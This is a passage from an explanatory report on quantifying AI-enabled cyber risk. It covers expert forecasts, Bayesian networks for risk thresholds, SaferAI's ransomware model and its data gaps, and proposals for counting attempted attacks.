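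The survey assumed that anyone could download the AI model and use it without safeguards. The median expert expected the capability to arrive in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of Claude Mythos, which appeared after the survey. They don't think their condition has been met, since no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would meet it.

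### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

To use such estimates, a company needs to know how close a model is to its threshold and how new evidence changes the answer. Jackson and colleagues, who criticised the vague wording of current thresholds, propose using Bayesian networks for this. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence others, and each possible state of a variable has a probability. When a user enters new evidence about one variable, a computer updates the probabilities of the rest.

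SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones that mainly calculate the chance of a successful attack from benchmark results. Jackson and colleagues want networks that can also infer the likely causes of an outcome, or show which defence would reduce the risk most. The final variable in such a network might give the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

Their example is phishing, with variables that include how realistic AI-written messages are, how well attackers can choose and study their victims, how much they can automate and how many attacks they send. Some of these affect each other. Better detection, for instance, could change the number of attacks. A network can include such links, but someone has to estimate the strength of each one. If data are scarce, an expert's opinion can stand in for a number of observations, and real observations can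 gradually outweigh it.

The data can also mislead. Jackson and colleagues cite Anti-Phishing Working Group counts in which the number of attacks rose 311% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. About half of that period came before ChatGPT, and the monthly count in April 2023 was higher than any since. Attributing the whole rise to AI would make a network greatly overestimate AI's effect. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining several sources for reasons like this, and checking whether a network would have predicted known incidents from the information available beforehand.

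They also stress that a network cannot determine how much risk is intolerable. That is a decision for society, and most of the people who bear the risk of cyberattacks are not those who release the models.

### What rests on data and what on judgement

In SaferAI's ransomware model, only the benchmark scores are direct measurements of AI.

| Input | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Measurement |
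| Number of attackers | Incident surveys combined with assumptions |
| Attempts per attacker | Mostly judgement, with some data on successful attacks |
| Chance of success without AI | Mostly judgement, because few records show where attacks fail |
| Damage per success | Reported losses and payments, which can change quickly |
| Effect of AI on each factor | Expert judgement |

Recent data can be a poor guide even where they exist. The average payment to affiliates of LockBit, one of the largest ransomware gangs, fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the gang.

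Murray and colleagues found that all four factors in their formula contribute similarly to the uncertainty. A new measurement would therefore be most useful if it informed several factors at once. A count of attempted attacks that includes failures and records whether the attackers used AI would probably narrow the estimates most, because it would help show how many attackers there are, how often they try and how often they succeed.

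Randomised trials would be the best complement, because they could replace some of the guesses about how much a given AI model helps at each stage. But nobody can run a realistic trial with a leading state's spies, and a trial can only test AI models that already exist. Trials would also mainly measure chances of success, on which the experts already agree most. The experts disagree more about the number of attackers and attempts, which a laboratory can't observe.

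No single organisation could count every attempted and successful attack, because AI companies, security companies and honeypots each record only part of what attackers do. A partial count would still be useful if the same organisations kept it in the same way for several years. Researchers could then check whether attempts and successes rose after a new AI model became available, and whether they rose as much as the experts had predicted.
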